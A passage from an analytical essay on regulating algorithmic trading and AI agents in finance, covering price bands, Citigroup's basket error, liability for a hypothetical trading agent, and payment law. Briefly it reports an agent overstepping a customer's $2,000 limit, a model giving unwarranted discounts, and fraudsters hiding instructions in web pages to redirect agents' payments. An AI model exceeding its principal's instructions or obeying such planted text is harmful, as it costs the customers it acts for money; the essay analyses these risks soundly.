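The rule's specific requirements applied to the final point at which a bad order could be stopped. The SEC relied on the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access to address the original mistake, which was installing code without a second check. Even a rule written for automated markets needed a broad clause to cover a failure that its specific requirements did not list.

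A more specific definition can miss risky programs. Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argues that the EU wrongly treats simpler execution algorithms as less risky and leaves some of them outside its definition. Article 17 doesn't cover a router that only chooses where to send an order. It would probably have covered SMARS, which also split orders, but a simpler router outside the definition could still send the same order thousands of times if its counter broke. Martins Pereira nevertheless praises the EU regime's structure and proposes small changes.

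### Price bands on August 24, 2015

On Monday, August 24, 2015, US markets opened after a sharp fall in Asian share prices. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study of that day's trading. SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, had fallen 7.8% by 9:35 and recovered much of the loss by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the index traded at least 10% below Friday's close.

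The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. Such a fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings, because traders can profit from any difference. That morning, traders had trouble valuing the holdings. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. The number of fund shares available near the best price was more than 90% below normal.

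The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which presents work by consultants, includes figures for three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. Trading in the third, an iShares fund, stopped twice, and between the halts its bid-ask spread rose to more than 250 times its usual size. The funds held nearly the same shares, so the extra trouble was in the trading of the iShares fund itself. The halts may not have caused it, since something had already gone wrong before the first one, but the first halt clearly didn't restore normal trading.

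Halts were most common among thinly traded funds. Of the 462 funds in the same analysis, 90 had at least one halt, including 66 of the 287 least traded but only one of the 48 most traded.

Restarting trading in a fund was harder than halting it. Many funds were listed on NYSE Arca, which limited how far prices could move in reopening auctions. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC staff's finding that those auctions left "many unexecuted order imbalances". If an auction couldn't reach a price that satisfied buyers and sellers, the next price band formed around the wrong price, and trading soon hit the band again. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, pointed out that the rules didn't require exchanges to reopen stocks in the same way.

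The bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as during most of the day, so prices could fall faster than they could later recover. A fund that fell by 10% twice would go from $100 to $90 and then to $81. If it could later rise only 5% before the band had to move, it would need five such rises to get back to $100, and any of them might cause another halt.

Meanwhile, a separate circuit breaker that stops all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% didn't go off. The official index used Friday's closing price for any company that hadn't yet opened on its main exchange, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The breaker's designers had assumed the index would be up to date.

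This rule was badly designed, and regulators and exchanges fixed it. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes the changes. Since November 2017, no exchange can restart trading in a stock until its main exchange has held a reopening auction, and the range of allowed prices widens gradually if the auction needs more time. An earlier change had corrected the starting prices for some bands, after which halts fell sharply. In 2019 the SEC made the bands permanent and ended the double-width bands at the open. Past data suggested this could quadruple how often stocks hit their bands during that period, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their quotes.

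### Did the bands help?

The price bands almost completely solved one problem, sudden trades at extreme prices. Accenture's shares fell to one cent in the flash crash. A 5% band around their earlier price of $39.98 would have blocked trades below about $37.98 unless the band had moved or trading had stopped first.

It is less clear that the bands improved on the circuit breakers they replaced. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) uses canceled trades as a rough measure of trades at clearly wrong prices. Cancellations fell when only the larger stocks had bands, but they also fell in stocks without bands, so the bands probably weren't the main reason. After the bands covered every stock, cancellations were more frequent than under the old breakers. Trading halts became rarer in large stocks and more common in small ones.

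The SEC relied partly on a study by the exchanges that found fewer cancellations. The two studies counted cancellations differently. If an exchange canceled 50 trades in one stock on one day, Moise and Flaherty counted 50, while the exchanges counted one. Their figures also predate the correction to the bands' starting prices. Another SEC staff paper found that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings, although the result depended on the method. The bands probably did some good, but the evidence that they improved on the old breakers is weaker than the SEC's confident approval suggests.

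The latest figures are inconclusive. In 2025 there were 10,763 halts, 22.5% more than in 2024. About 65% were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. Average volatility across smaller companies barely changed, so higher volatility doesn't obviously explain the increase. The LULD Plan Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to change the width of the price bands. It is working on bands for overnight trading, which the current ones don't cover.

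The market-wide circuit breaker has a better record. It halted trading in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and the MWCB Working Group concluded after reviewing it that it worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. But no one can know how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Britain kept its version of Article 17 after leaving the EU, and Citigroup's London trading firm had to follow it. On May 2, 2022, one of the firm's traders meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed the value into the box for the number of units. The price works out at roughly $7,650 a unit, so the trader had entered an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

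| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Amount the order-entry system blocked | $248 billion |
| Amount the trading system blocked on arrival | $7 billion |
| Amount the trading system suspended during the sale | $163 billion |
| Shares sold | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the order over the rest of the day, so it had sold relatively little when the trader noticed the mistake and canceled the order 14 minutes after entering it. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

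The order-entry system had shown the trader 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. It allowed the trader to dismiss most of them without scrolling down, which the trader did. The system had no block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London had a limit of $2 billion for each stock, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so many orders fit under it. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

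The people who should have spotted the sale missed it. The team that normally watched such trades had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. That desk didn't act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out most of the alerts it received, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

Citigroup told Banking Dive that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but the trader who made the error also found it, so the quick correction is little evidence that the monitoring worked.

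The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of Britain's banks and largest investment firms, had been warning Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and didn't follow an order through all of them. Some of the weaknesses had been exposed by an earlier accident in May 2018, when the firm bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale and lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software didn't link the two orders or list the largest problems first.

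The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The PRA's action was its first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Germany's regulator, BaFin, separately fined Citigroup's EU business €12.975 million for inadequate limits and controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The EU business had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained legally responsible for it.

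Citigroup's failure is therefore another case of poor compliance, and of slow enforcement. Supervisors had identified the weakness years before the accident, and Citigroup made most of the repairs during those years, but the block was still missing when the accident happened. The rules also gave Citigroup a lot of discretion, because the technical standards require a maximum value for each order but let the firm choose it. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion was too high to be of much use. By contrast, the price bands and the ban on stub quotes set numbers that firms can't choose.

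The FCA found that Citigroup had broken the algorithm rule and two general principles, on skill and care and on managing its affairs responsibly. It is hard to identify anything Citigroup did wrong that only the algorithm rule covered, so supporters of existing duties can fairly argue that the FCA could have punished the firm without that rule. The algorithm rule may still have helped by telling supervisors what to look for before anything went wrong, but they found problems and didn't prevent the accident.

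Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight and stopped in a third of the time, but better rules may not be the reason, because the accidents were very different. Knight's program kept creating new orders, while Citigroup's algorithm was slowly carrying out one mistaken order that somebody could cancel. The comparison does support automatic limits, which blocked or suspended more than $400 billion of Citigroup's order while the people monitoring it missed the alerts. It doesn't show whether Citigroup had those limits because of the rules or would have built them anyway.

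### Two proposals that regulators dropped

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT (automated trading), which would have put duties directly on firms that trade futures by algorithm. Some firms trading their own money through a direct electronic connection would have had to register, so the rule might have closed a gap in which futures firms are regulated, similar to the gap in Treasuries. Firms would also have had to test their algorithms, limit their orders and keep their source code available for the government to inspect without a subpoena. That last requirement caused an outcry, because a trading firm's code may be its most valuable secret.

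The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016, then withdrew it in 2020 and adopted three short risk principles for futures exchanges instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and respond to disruptions from electronic trading, apply their own controls to incoming orders, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The CFTC argued that detailed requirements could become outdated and that exchanges and firms had already developed many of the controls.

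Putting the duties on exchanges avoids having to define an algorithmic trader, and every order has to pass through the exchange. An exchange used this position well during the flash crash, when it paused trading for five seconds. But an exchange can't see what a firm is doing in other markets or how it tests its code. If a futures firm has an accident like Knight's, the CFTC may find it harder to show which of the firm's duties covered the mistake.

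The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize the effect of conflicts of interest in their use of the technology. For example, a brokerage app might encourage customers to trade more often because the broker earns more when they do. Telling customers about the conflict wouldn't have been enough. But the proposal defined the technology to include almost any method of predicting or guiding investment behavior, and critics objected that even a spreadsheet might count.

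Azzutti cited this proposal in 2024 as a sign of regulators' concern about AI, but noted that reforms had "yet to materialize". The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals from the previous administration, and said it would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

Neither withdrawal shows that the rules would have failed. Regulation AT lost support largely because of one specific demand, and the SEC's proposal because its definition was too broad. A narrower SEC rule on apps that encourage excessive trading might have been easier to defend, but it might have needed rewriting once customers began using AI agents instead of apps.

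### Rules for AI can age quickly too

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act is already a poor fit for AI agents. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use. They say the Act is based on the assumptions that an AI system has clear limits when someone starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a well-defined role. But an agent can use new tools, plan long series of actions and work in places its supplier never considered.

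The Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate shows the difficulty. A lender can check a credit model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with which borrowers repaid. But if an agent must balance fairness against efficiency in distributing limited housing assistance, there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with.

Even a simple business task can be hard to score. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. Anthropic could not have learned from a good average score across these tasks which ones would lose money.

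The Act's strictest duties also depend partly on what a system is intended for. A company could sell an agent for general office work, and a customer could then use it to judge loan applications. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough. Lawmakers also amended the Act in 2026. A company that adapts a general system for a high-risk use becomes the legal provider. The original provider must then supply documents and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system this way.

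Despite these problems, the Act's definition of an AI system has lasted better than some of its requirements. The definition mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that it covers most agents. Their argument is also a prediction based on the Act's text, since the high-risk duties haven't started yet. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. A voluntary code now helps providers follow these rules. It calls for testing models with the tools an agent would use, and lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. This is close to the mix of broad law and detailed, replaceable guidance that Koops recommended in 2006.

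The extra detail Azzutti values can also go out of date sooner, which complicates his case for applying something like the AI Act to trading. Article 17's coverage depends only on whether a program makes certain decisions about orders with little human involvement, so it can cover an AI agent as easily as an old set of if-then instructions. Its testing rules may be harder to apply, because they require a new test after a substantial change, and if an agent learns a little from every trade, it is unclear when the changes become substantial.

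### How to find out whether the rules work

Serious accidents are too rare for counts before and after a rule to show whether it worked. Suppose a market has one every two years on average, and a new rule halves the rate. You would expect 24 accidents in the 48 years before the rule and 12 in the 48 years after it. Chance would typically move that difference by about 6, so it would take nearly a century of data for the expected improvement to be twice the usual variation. By then, the market and the software would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

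A new rule can also make accidents more visible. Much of what the public knows about Knight and Citigroup comes from regulators who investigated failures in the firms' controls. A similar mistake at a firm with no duty to maintain such controls might stay private, which would make that firm look safer. It is also hard to count the errors that controls prevent, because a blocked order never reaches the market.

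Introducing a rule for some firms or stocks before others gives a better comparison. The price bands began with larger stocks, so Moise and Flaherty could see that cancellations were also falling in stocks without bands. But large and small stocks trade differently, so that comparison was imperfect. Regulators would learn more by choosing at random which go first. Firms may object to unequal treatment, though, and supervisors may not want to delay a rule they believe prevents disasters.

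Instead of waiting for accidents, supervisors could ask firms to run the same set of deliberate errors through copies of their live systems, including a sale thousands of times too large and a router that doesn't stop when an order is complete. Supervisors would measure how much would have reached the market and how long staff took to react. Comparing the results for firms under Article 17 with those for similar futures firms that Regulation AT would have covered would give some evidence about the value of rules written for algorithms.

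To separate the effect of the rules from that of enforcement, supervisors could warn a randomly chosen half of the firms that they will face another test within a year, then test all the firms at the end of that year. If the warned firms improved much more than the others under the same rules, closer supervision would probably do more good than rewording the rules. The hardest part would be making the copies realistic enough, since Citigroup's systems had also gone through testing one at a time.

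## AI agents that act for a customer through other firms

In 2026, US retail brokers began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to their brokerage accounts, so that an agent can trade without asking the customer about each order. If the agent makes a bad trade, it is fairly clear under US law that the customer bears the loss at first. It is much less clear whether she can recover any of it from the agent's developer, the model provider or the broker. That depends in large part on whether the developer counts as an investment adviser, which regulators don't seem to have decided for this kind of agent.

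### The brokers' disclaimers and the letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about these arrangements. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* identifies them as members of the House Financial Services Committee. According to their letter, brokers had told customers that they had no control over the agents and did not supervise, monitor, recommend or audit them. The brokers also warned that an agent might misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information or behave unexpectedly.

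The representatives asked the SEC 13 questions in their letter. The most important were when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser, what liability developers face, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's obligations. They also asked whether the SEC gave any company formal approval before the launch, whether it has required safeguards such as limits on order size, and whether Congress needs to act. They wanted the SEC to return to the issues in its withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics.

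They requested written answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. The letter doesn't mention a customer who has lost money this way, so it is better evidence of legal uncertainty than of harm.

### One mistaken trade

Suppose Ruth has $30,000 in her account at Alder, her broker. She subscribes to a trading agent from Damson, a small software company. The agent runs on a model from Elm, a large AI company. (Damson and Elm are invented too.) Ruth tells the agent to invest for growth and never to put more than $2,000 into any one company.

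The agent keeps a running summary of its instructions. A few weeks later Elm updates its model, and the new version leaves Ruth's limit out of the summary. The agent then buys 1,000 shares of a single company at $20. The next day the price falls to $17, and Ruth notices and sells, losing $3,000. If the agent had kept to her limit, she would have owned 100 shares and lost $300, so the mistake cost her $2,700.

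| Party | What it clearly has to do | What is disputed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Pay for the shares | Very little | Intent, though contract law mostly closes it |
| Damson | Keep its contract with Ruth; not defraud her | Whether it is an investment adviser | Perimeter |
| Elm | Keep its contract with Damson | Whether it owes Ruth anything | Perimeter and reasons |
| Alder | Seek the best price; control order risk; keep records | Whether it must watch the agent | Reasons |
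| The exchange | Apply its own trading rules | Very little | None |

Ruth can't get out of this purchase just because she never chose it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Ruth connected the agent to her account, and Alder's terms almost certainly make her responsible for its orders. The seller received an ordinary order at the market price and did nothing wrong. The exchange can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but $20 was the right price that day. The exchange received the order from Alder and may not know that an AI agent was involved.

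Alder has more duties than the exchange, but it probably didn't breach them in this trade. It got Ruth the best price available. The Market Access Rule requires it to block erroneous orders, but the $20,000 order was far below the $1 million limit on her account. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy, and Alder recommended neither. If Alder had promoted Damson's agent as a good way to invest, Ruth could argue that it had recommended a strategy.

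FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply when they use AI, including AI from an outside vendor. That covers a tool Alder buys for its own work. But Ruth chose Damson, so Alder can say the agent is her tool, not its own.

Alder's disclaimer matters less than it might seem. The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or with SEC or FINRA rules, so Alder still owes Ruth best execution after she clicks "I agree". But if no rule requires Alder to supervise her agent, there is no such duty for the disclaimer to waive. The representatives' question about the broker's existing obligations is a good one because the answer would show which disclaimers have no effect and which merely describe the law.

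Damson is the hardest to classify. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about buying or selling securities. This definition is based on the activity, so it applies whatever technology is used. Robo-advisers, which run automated portfolios for customers, generally register under the Act. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which includes acting in their best interest. There is a strong argument that Damson is an adviser, because it charges a subscription and its agent picks shares for Ruth in particular.

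Damson will say that it sells software and that Ruth decided how to use it. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of genuine, impersonal investment newsletters was not an adviser under the Act. That doesn't help Damson much, because trading in one customer's account is personal. But if Damson sold a general assistant that answers email and books flights, and Ruth connected it to Alder herself, it would be much harder to say that Damson was in the business of giving investment advice, even if the assistant made the same trade. Damson does have customers, so it couldn't use the argument that defeated the SEC's dealer rule.

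Elm is even further removed from Ruth, since it has no contract with her and may supply the same model to thousands of developers. If she sued Elm for negligence, she would face the economic loss rule, under which courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses from the maker of a faulty product. A fraud claim would require intent or recklessness, and nobody at Elm meant for the model to fail to retain her limit.

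Yet Elm may be the only company that can explain the trade. Damson has a log of what the agent did, and Alder has a record of the order, but Elm has the old and new versions of the model. The German credit agency SCHUFA was in a similar position, because it understood the score while the lender made the decision. Ruth is worse off than a rejected borrower, because US law doesn't require anyone to give her reasons for a trade in her own account.

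### The reply from agency law

People who trust existing law can reasonably reply that a program is a tool and that the law binds whoever uses it. The best-known example is a small Canadian case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

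In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to disagree.

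The result is the same under US agency law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, only a person, including a company, can be a principal or an agent in the legal sense. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction.

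This rules out the idea that nobody is responsible because "the AI did it". But it works best when the company that uses the program also deals with the person the program harms, as Air Canada did. Here Ruth is using the agent to deal with Alder and the market, so the principle that made the airline responsible for its chatbot makes her responsible for her agent. The case would mostly protect Alder against Ruth, its customer, although many people cite it as protecting customers from AI.

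Agency law offers Ruth another route. Damson's program can't be her legal agent, but Damson can be if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Courts look at the actual relationship, so a line in the terms of service saying Damson is not her agent wouldn't settle the matter. A human agent who ignored a $2,000 limit would normally owe Ruth the resulting loss, because an agent has a duty to follow lawful instructions.

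Damson may have agreed to act for Ruth, because its AI agent looks more like a continuing service than a product she took home. The AI agent runs on Damson's servers, changes when Damson or its supplier updates it, and makes decisions while Ruth is asleep. If she had bought a spreadsheet that suggested trades, Damson would clearly not have agreed to act for her. A court could reasonably find that Damson was Ruth's agent, but the contract can still narrow Damson's duties, and I don't expect courts to be consistent at first.

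### When every company disclaims control

Each company in Ruth's case can truthfully say that it has only partial control. Alder controls access to the account but not the agent. Damson chose Elm's model and could test each new version, but it doesn't control the model. Elm decides when to update the model but doesn't control what developers build with it. A court would probably ask what each company could reasonably have done to prevent the mistake.

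Damson has the weakest defense for this trade. It could have stored Ruth's limit as a fixed setting outside the model and checked every order against it, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. Defenders of existing law can fairly say that one identifiable company was careless, and that recognizing this doesn't require a new theory of AI liability.

Ruth may still have trouble collecting the money. Damson's terms might limit its liability to a year's subscription, say $240, and require arbitration. Alder's customer agreement probably sends disputes to FINRA's arbitration forum, which Damson doesn't have to join because it isn't a FINRA member. Ruth could need two separate cases to recover $2,700, and in each one the company taking part could blame the absent one. If a case costs her $1,000 and has a one-in-three chance of recovering everything, she can expect to get back $900, which is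 less than the cost of bringing it. FINRA's arbitrators also usually give no written reasons, so other customers would learn very little from her case even if she won.

Registering Damson as an adviser would help mainly by letting SEC examiners inspect its testing and records before many customers had lost money. It would do less to help customers recover their losses, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act. Under the Act, they can only cancel the contract and recover what they paid under it, although state law may give them more.

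The agency-law reply is correct that the law always binds somebody. It is much weaker as a defense of the present arrangement, because the party bound is usually the customer, who is least able to find or fix the fault. Customers would be considerably better off if courts treated developers like Damson as agents and refused to enforce very low caps on their liability.

### The CFTC's questions about registration and identity

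Futures regulators have started asking the same questions. In September 2026 the CFTC announced a series of public roundtables, starting with one on AI and agentic finance on October 28. *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes two sessions, one on how "Super Intelligence", the agency's term, might change trading, pricing and risk management in derivatives markets, and the other on agents that carry out transactions for market participants. Most of the panelists it names are from technology and trading companies.

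According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the panel's agenda left open whether and how the CFTC's rules apply to agents' transactions, and it proposed no new rule.

EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig, the CFTC's chairman, imagined a household appliance that earns rewards on the cryptocurrency Ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether its developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. Selig said that the present framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. He also said that agents could give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that only institutions have now.

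His point about identity is correct, and the CFTC's own reporting rules illustrate it. They define the controller of a trading account as a natural person who actually directs the trading. If an AI agent directs it, there is no obvious name to enter on the form. This is a nuisance when the account is at a registered broker, which knows who opened it, but a much bigger problem for a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't opened through any firm.

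There is more law on registration than Selig's question suggests. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a company selling a program called Recurrence should have registered as a commodity trading advisor, the futures equivalent of an investment adviser. The program gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures, and the company encouraged them to follow the signals mechanically. A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born*, another federal court had held that requiring publishers of general trading newsletters and software to register violated their freedom of speech. The CFTC then exempted from registration advisors who neither direct customers' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular customers.

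An agent that trades in a customer's account seems to fall outside that exemption, so Damson would probably have to register if it sold a futures agent. But neither case involved a general-purpose assistant, and the company in *Vartuli* was clearly selling a trading system. The old cases close the perimeter gap only for specialist developers, and developers of general-purpose assistants may end up with far more users.

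The CFTC may address this eventually. According to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, the agency has been meeting firms that want to build AI models into advisory software and exchange systems.

### Five levels of autonomy

The agents in these examples act almost alone, but many others only explain or recommend. In his review for the FCA, Mills sorts agents into five levels, each named after the role left to the human. He illustrates each level with the example of someone who wants a better savings account.

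1. As an operator, the human uses AI as a tool, for example to summarize an account's terms.
2. As a collaborator, she compares accounts together with the AI and refines the search.
3. As a consultant, she supplies her preferences while the AI builds a plan for switching.
4. As an approver, she signs off on an application or transfer that the AI has prepared.
5. As an observer, she lets the AI act within limits she set earlier, and checks the log afterwards.

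Ruth was an observer. If Damson's agent had asked her to approve each order, she would have been an approver and might have noticed that $20,000 was ten times her limit. But she might instead have tapped "yes" without reading, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings.

Mills then judges how well five parts of British regulation cope at each level. The table shortens his wording.

| Regime | 1 Operator | 2 Collaborator | 3 Consultant | 4 Approver | 5 Observer |
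|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Works | Works | More complex | Under pressure | Firms may exploit the boundary |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Pressure emerging | Under pressure | May no longer fit |
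| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Under pressure | Failures may spread across the system |

The two regimes that hold up best govern how authorised firms behave. The perimeter, which determines who needs authorisation, comes under strain at level 2. The Treasury market had a similar problem, where the dealers' duties were reasonable but many of the firms doing the work weren't subject to them. Operational resilience is under strain from the start because firms rely on the same few suppliers even when they use AI only to summarize documents.

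Britain distinguishes regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation, from guidance, which only informs people or narrows their options. A general chatbot can move from guidance to advice in practice by suggesting what one person should do with her pension. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they can't offer similar help without meeting rules the AI companies don't face. About 26% of people in his consumer research trusted general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realized that they wouldn't have formal routes to compensation. A customer of an authorised firm can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, a much better option than Ruth's two arbitrations.

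The table records the judgment Mills reached after consulting the industry, and he didn't test the regimes against actual cases. The row on the perimeter is also open to challenge. British law already requires authorisation for managing someone else's investments as a business if the manager exercises discretion. A developer whose agent runs a portfolio by itself looks more like an investment manager than one whose chatbot merely suggests a fund, so the perimeter could fit some level 5 agents better than level 3 ones. That depends on whether the law treats the discretion as the developer's or the customer's, the same question Damson raises in the United States.

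### When an agent pays

Whether a payment was "authorised" matters in payment law because a bank must usually refund one that wasn't. Mills gives the example of a person asking an agent to book a standard train fare from London to Cardiff. She might set a limit of £60, and the agent might spend £180 on a first-class seat. An American customer's agent could make the same mistake in dollars.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is the main law for US debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it, unless she gave that person her card, code or other means of access. The official comments on the rule cover a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers. If that person goes beyond what she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that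 person's transfers.

This works against customers who use agents. If the law treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. If it treats the developer as a person to whom she gave access, the exception applies. She pays the extra $120 in both cases, and the train company has no reason to return it.

US law applies a different test to credit cards. A customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own conduct reasonably leads others to think that someone may act for her. Giving an agent her card details probably creates apparent authority, so she would probably lose under this test too.

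Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with her bank. If she and the bank had agreed a £60 limit for the agent, the £180 payment would fall outside her consent and the bank would have to refund it. If she had told only the agent about the limit, the bank would have seen a normal payment with the correct credentials. The bank might also argue that she broke its security rules by sharing those credentials.

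Fraud is a harder problem. A fraudster could hide instructions on a web page that tell visiting agents to send money to the wrong account. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000. The rule's drafters had deceived humans in mind, and it isn't clear that the rule covers a customer whose agent was deceived without her knowledge. It would be odd to protect her less because the fraudster deceived her agent instead of her.

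Mills argues that payment frameworks assume a human approves each payment. This is more true of British security checks than of the definition of consent, which already covers a series of payments. For many online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity in two ways and link the approval to a particular amount and recipient. A customer can't complete these checks while asleep. But British banks already let customers approve some recurring transfers of varying size in advance, within a limit, for example to move spare cash into savings. An agent's payments could work similarly.

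### Mandates the other firms can read

The main proposed fix is a verifiable mandate, a digital record of what the customer has allowed. She signs it with a cryptographic key so that other companies can check that it is genuine and unaltered. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, takes roughly this approach. If the customer won't be there for the purchase, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a shop check that a visiting program is a recognized agent and not a malicious bot.

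Mills wants the FCA to help develop a trusted agent protocol for finance more broadly. The protocol would link each agent to a customer and to limits the customer can revoke, and it would record who allowed what. That would largely answer Selig's question about how to find the customer behind a trade.

A mandate helps because it shows the customer's limit to the bank, instead of leaving it in her private conversation with the agent. In the train example, the bank could see the £60 limit and refuse the payment. If it paid anyway, the customer could prove that she hadn't consented. But a mandate can also count against her. If the agent buys a £55 ticket for the wrong day, the payment is within the limit, and the bank can use her signature to show that she authorised it. Mandates help stop an agent from exceeding its instructions but do little when it follows them badly, so somebody still has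 to decide who pays for poor choices within the limit.

The same approach would have saved Ruth $2,700. If she had set her $2,000 limit at Alder as well as telling the agent, Alder's system could have rejected the order, whatever Elm's update had done to the agent's memory. Alder is well placed to check orders against a limit because every order from the agent must pass through it. The check would also be simple enough to test thoroughly. John Lothian News reports that industry participants in a CFTC discussion proposed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what it should. That is realistic for a rule that compares an order with a limit, although nobody can currently do it for a large language model's investment decisions.

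Brokers may be reluctant to offer such limits voluntarily. A broker that enforces a customer's instructions to her agent would find it harder to deny having any control over what the agent does, and a customer whose limit failed would have an obvious claim against the broker. The SEC could remove that disincentive by requiring every broker that accepts outside agents to let customers set limits on order size and on holdings in one company, and to enforce those limits. This would not settle whether Damson is an adviser, but it would prevent many of the losses that make the question urgent.

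## What happens when agents from different firms interact

A limit enforced at Alder, Ruth's broker, would stop her agent from making one oversized purchase. It wouldn't stop thousands of agents at different firms from doing damage together while each stayed within its own limit, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. This gap between firms seems to return with AI agents. On stock exchanges it is probably no wider than before, because halts and price bands also apply to agents' orders. It is wider in most other places, where nobody can stop all the agents at once. However, most of the evidence comes from experiments, few of which involve agents working for different people.

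### One agent each, or one for everyone

The experiment closest to the situation of separate firms is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which had groups of simulated users share something they all needed, such as a computing budget or appointments at a clinic. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, and these agents could usually message each other. They had no common goal, but the conflicts were mild enough to allow sensible compromises.

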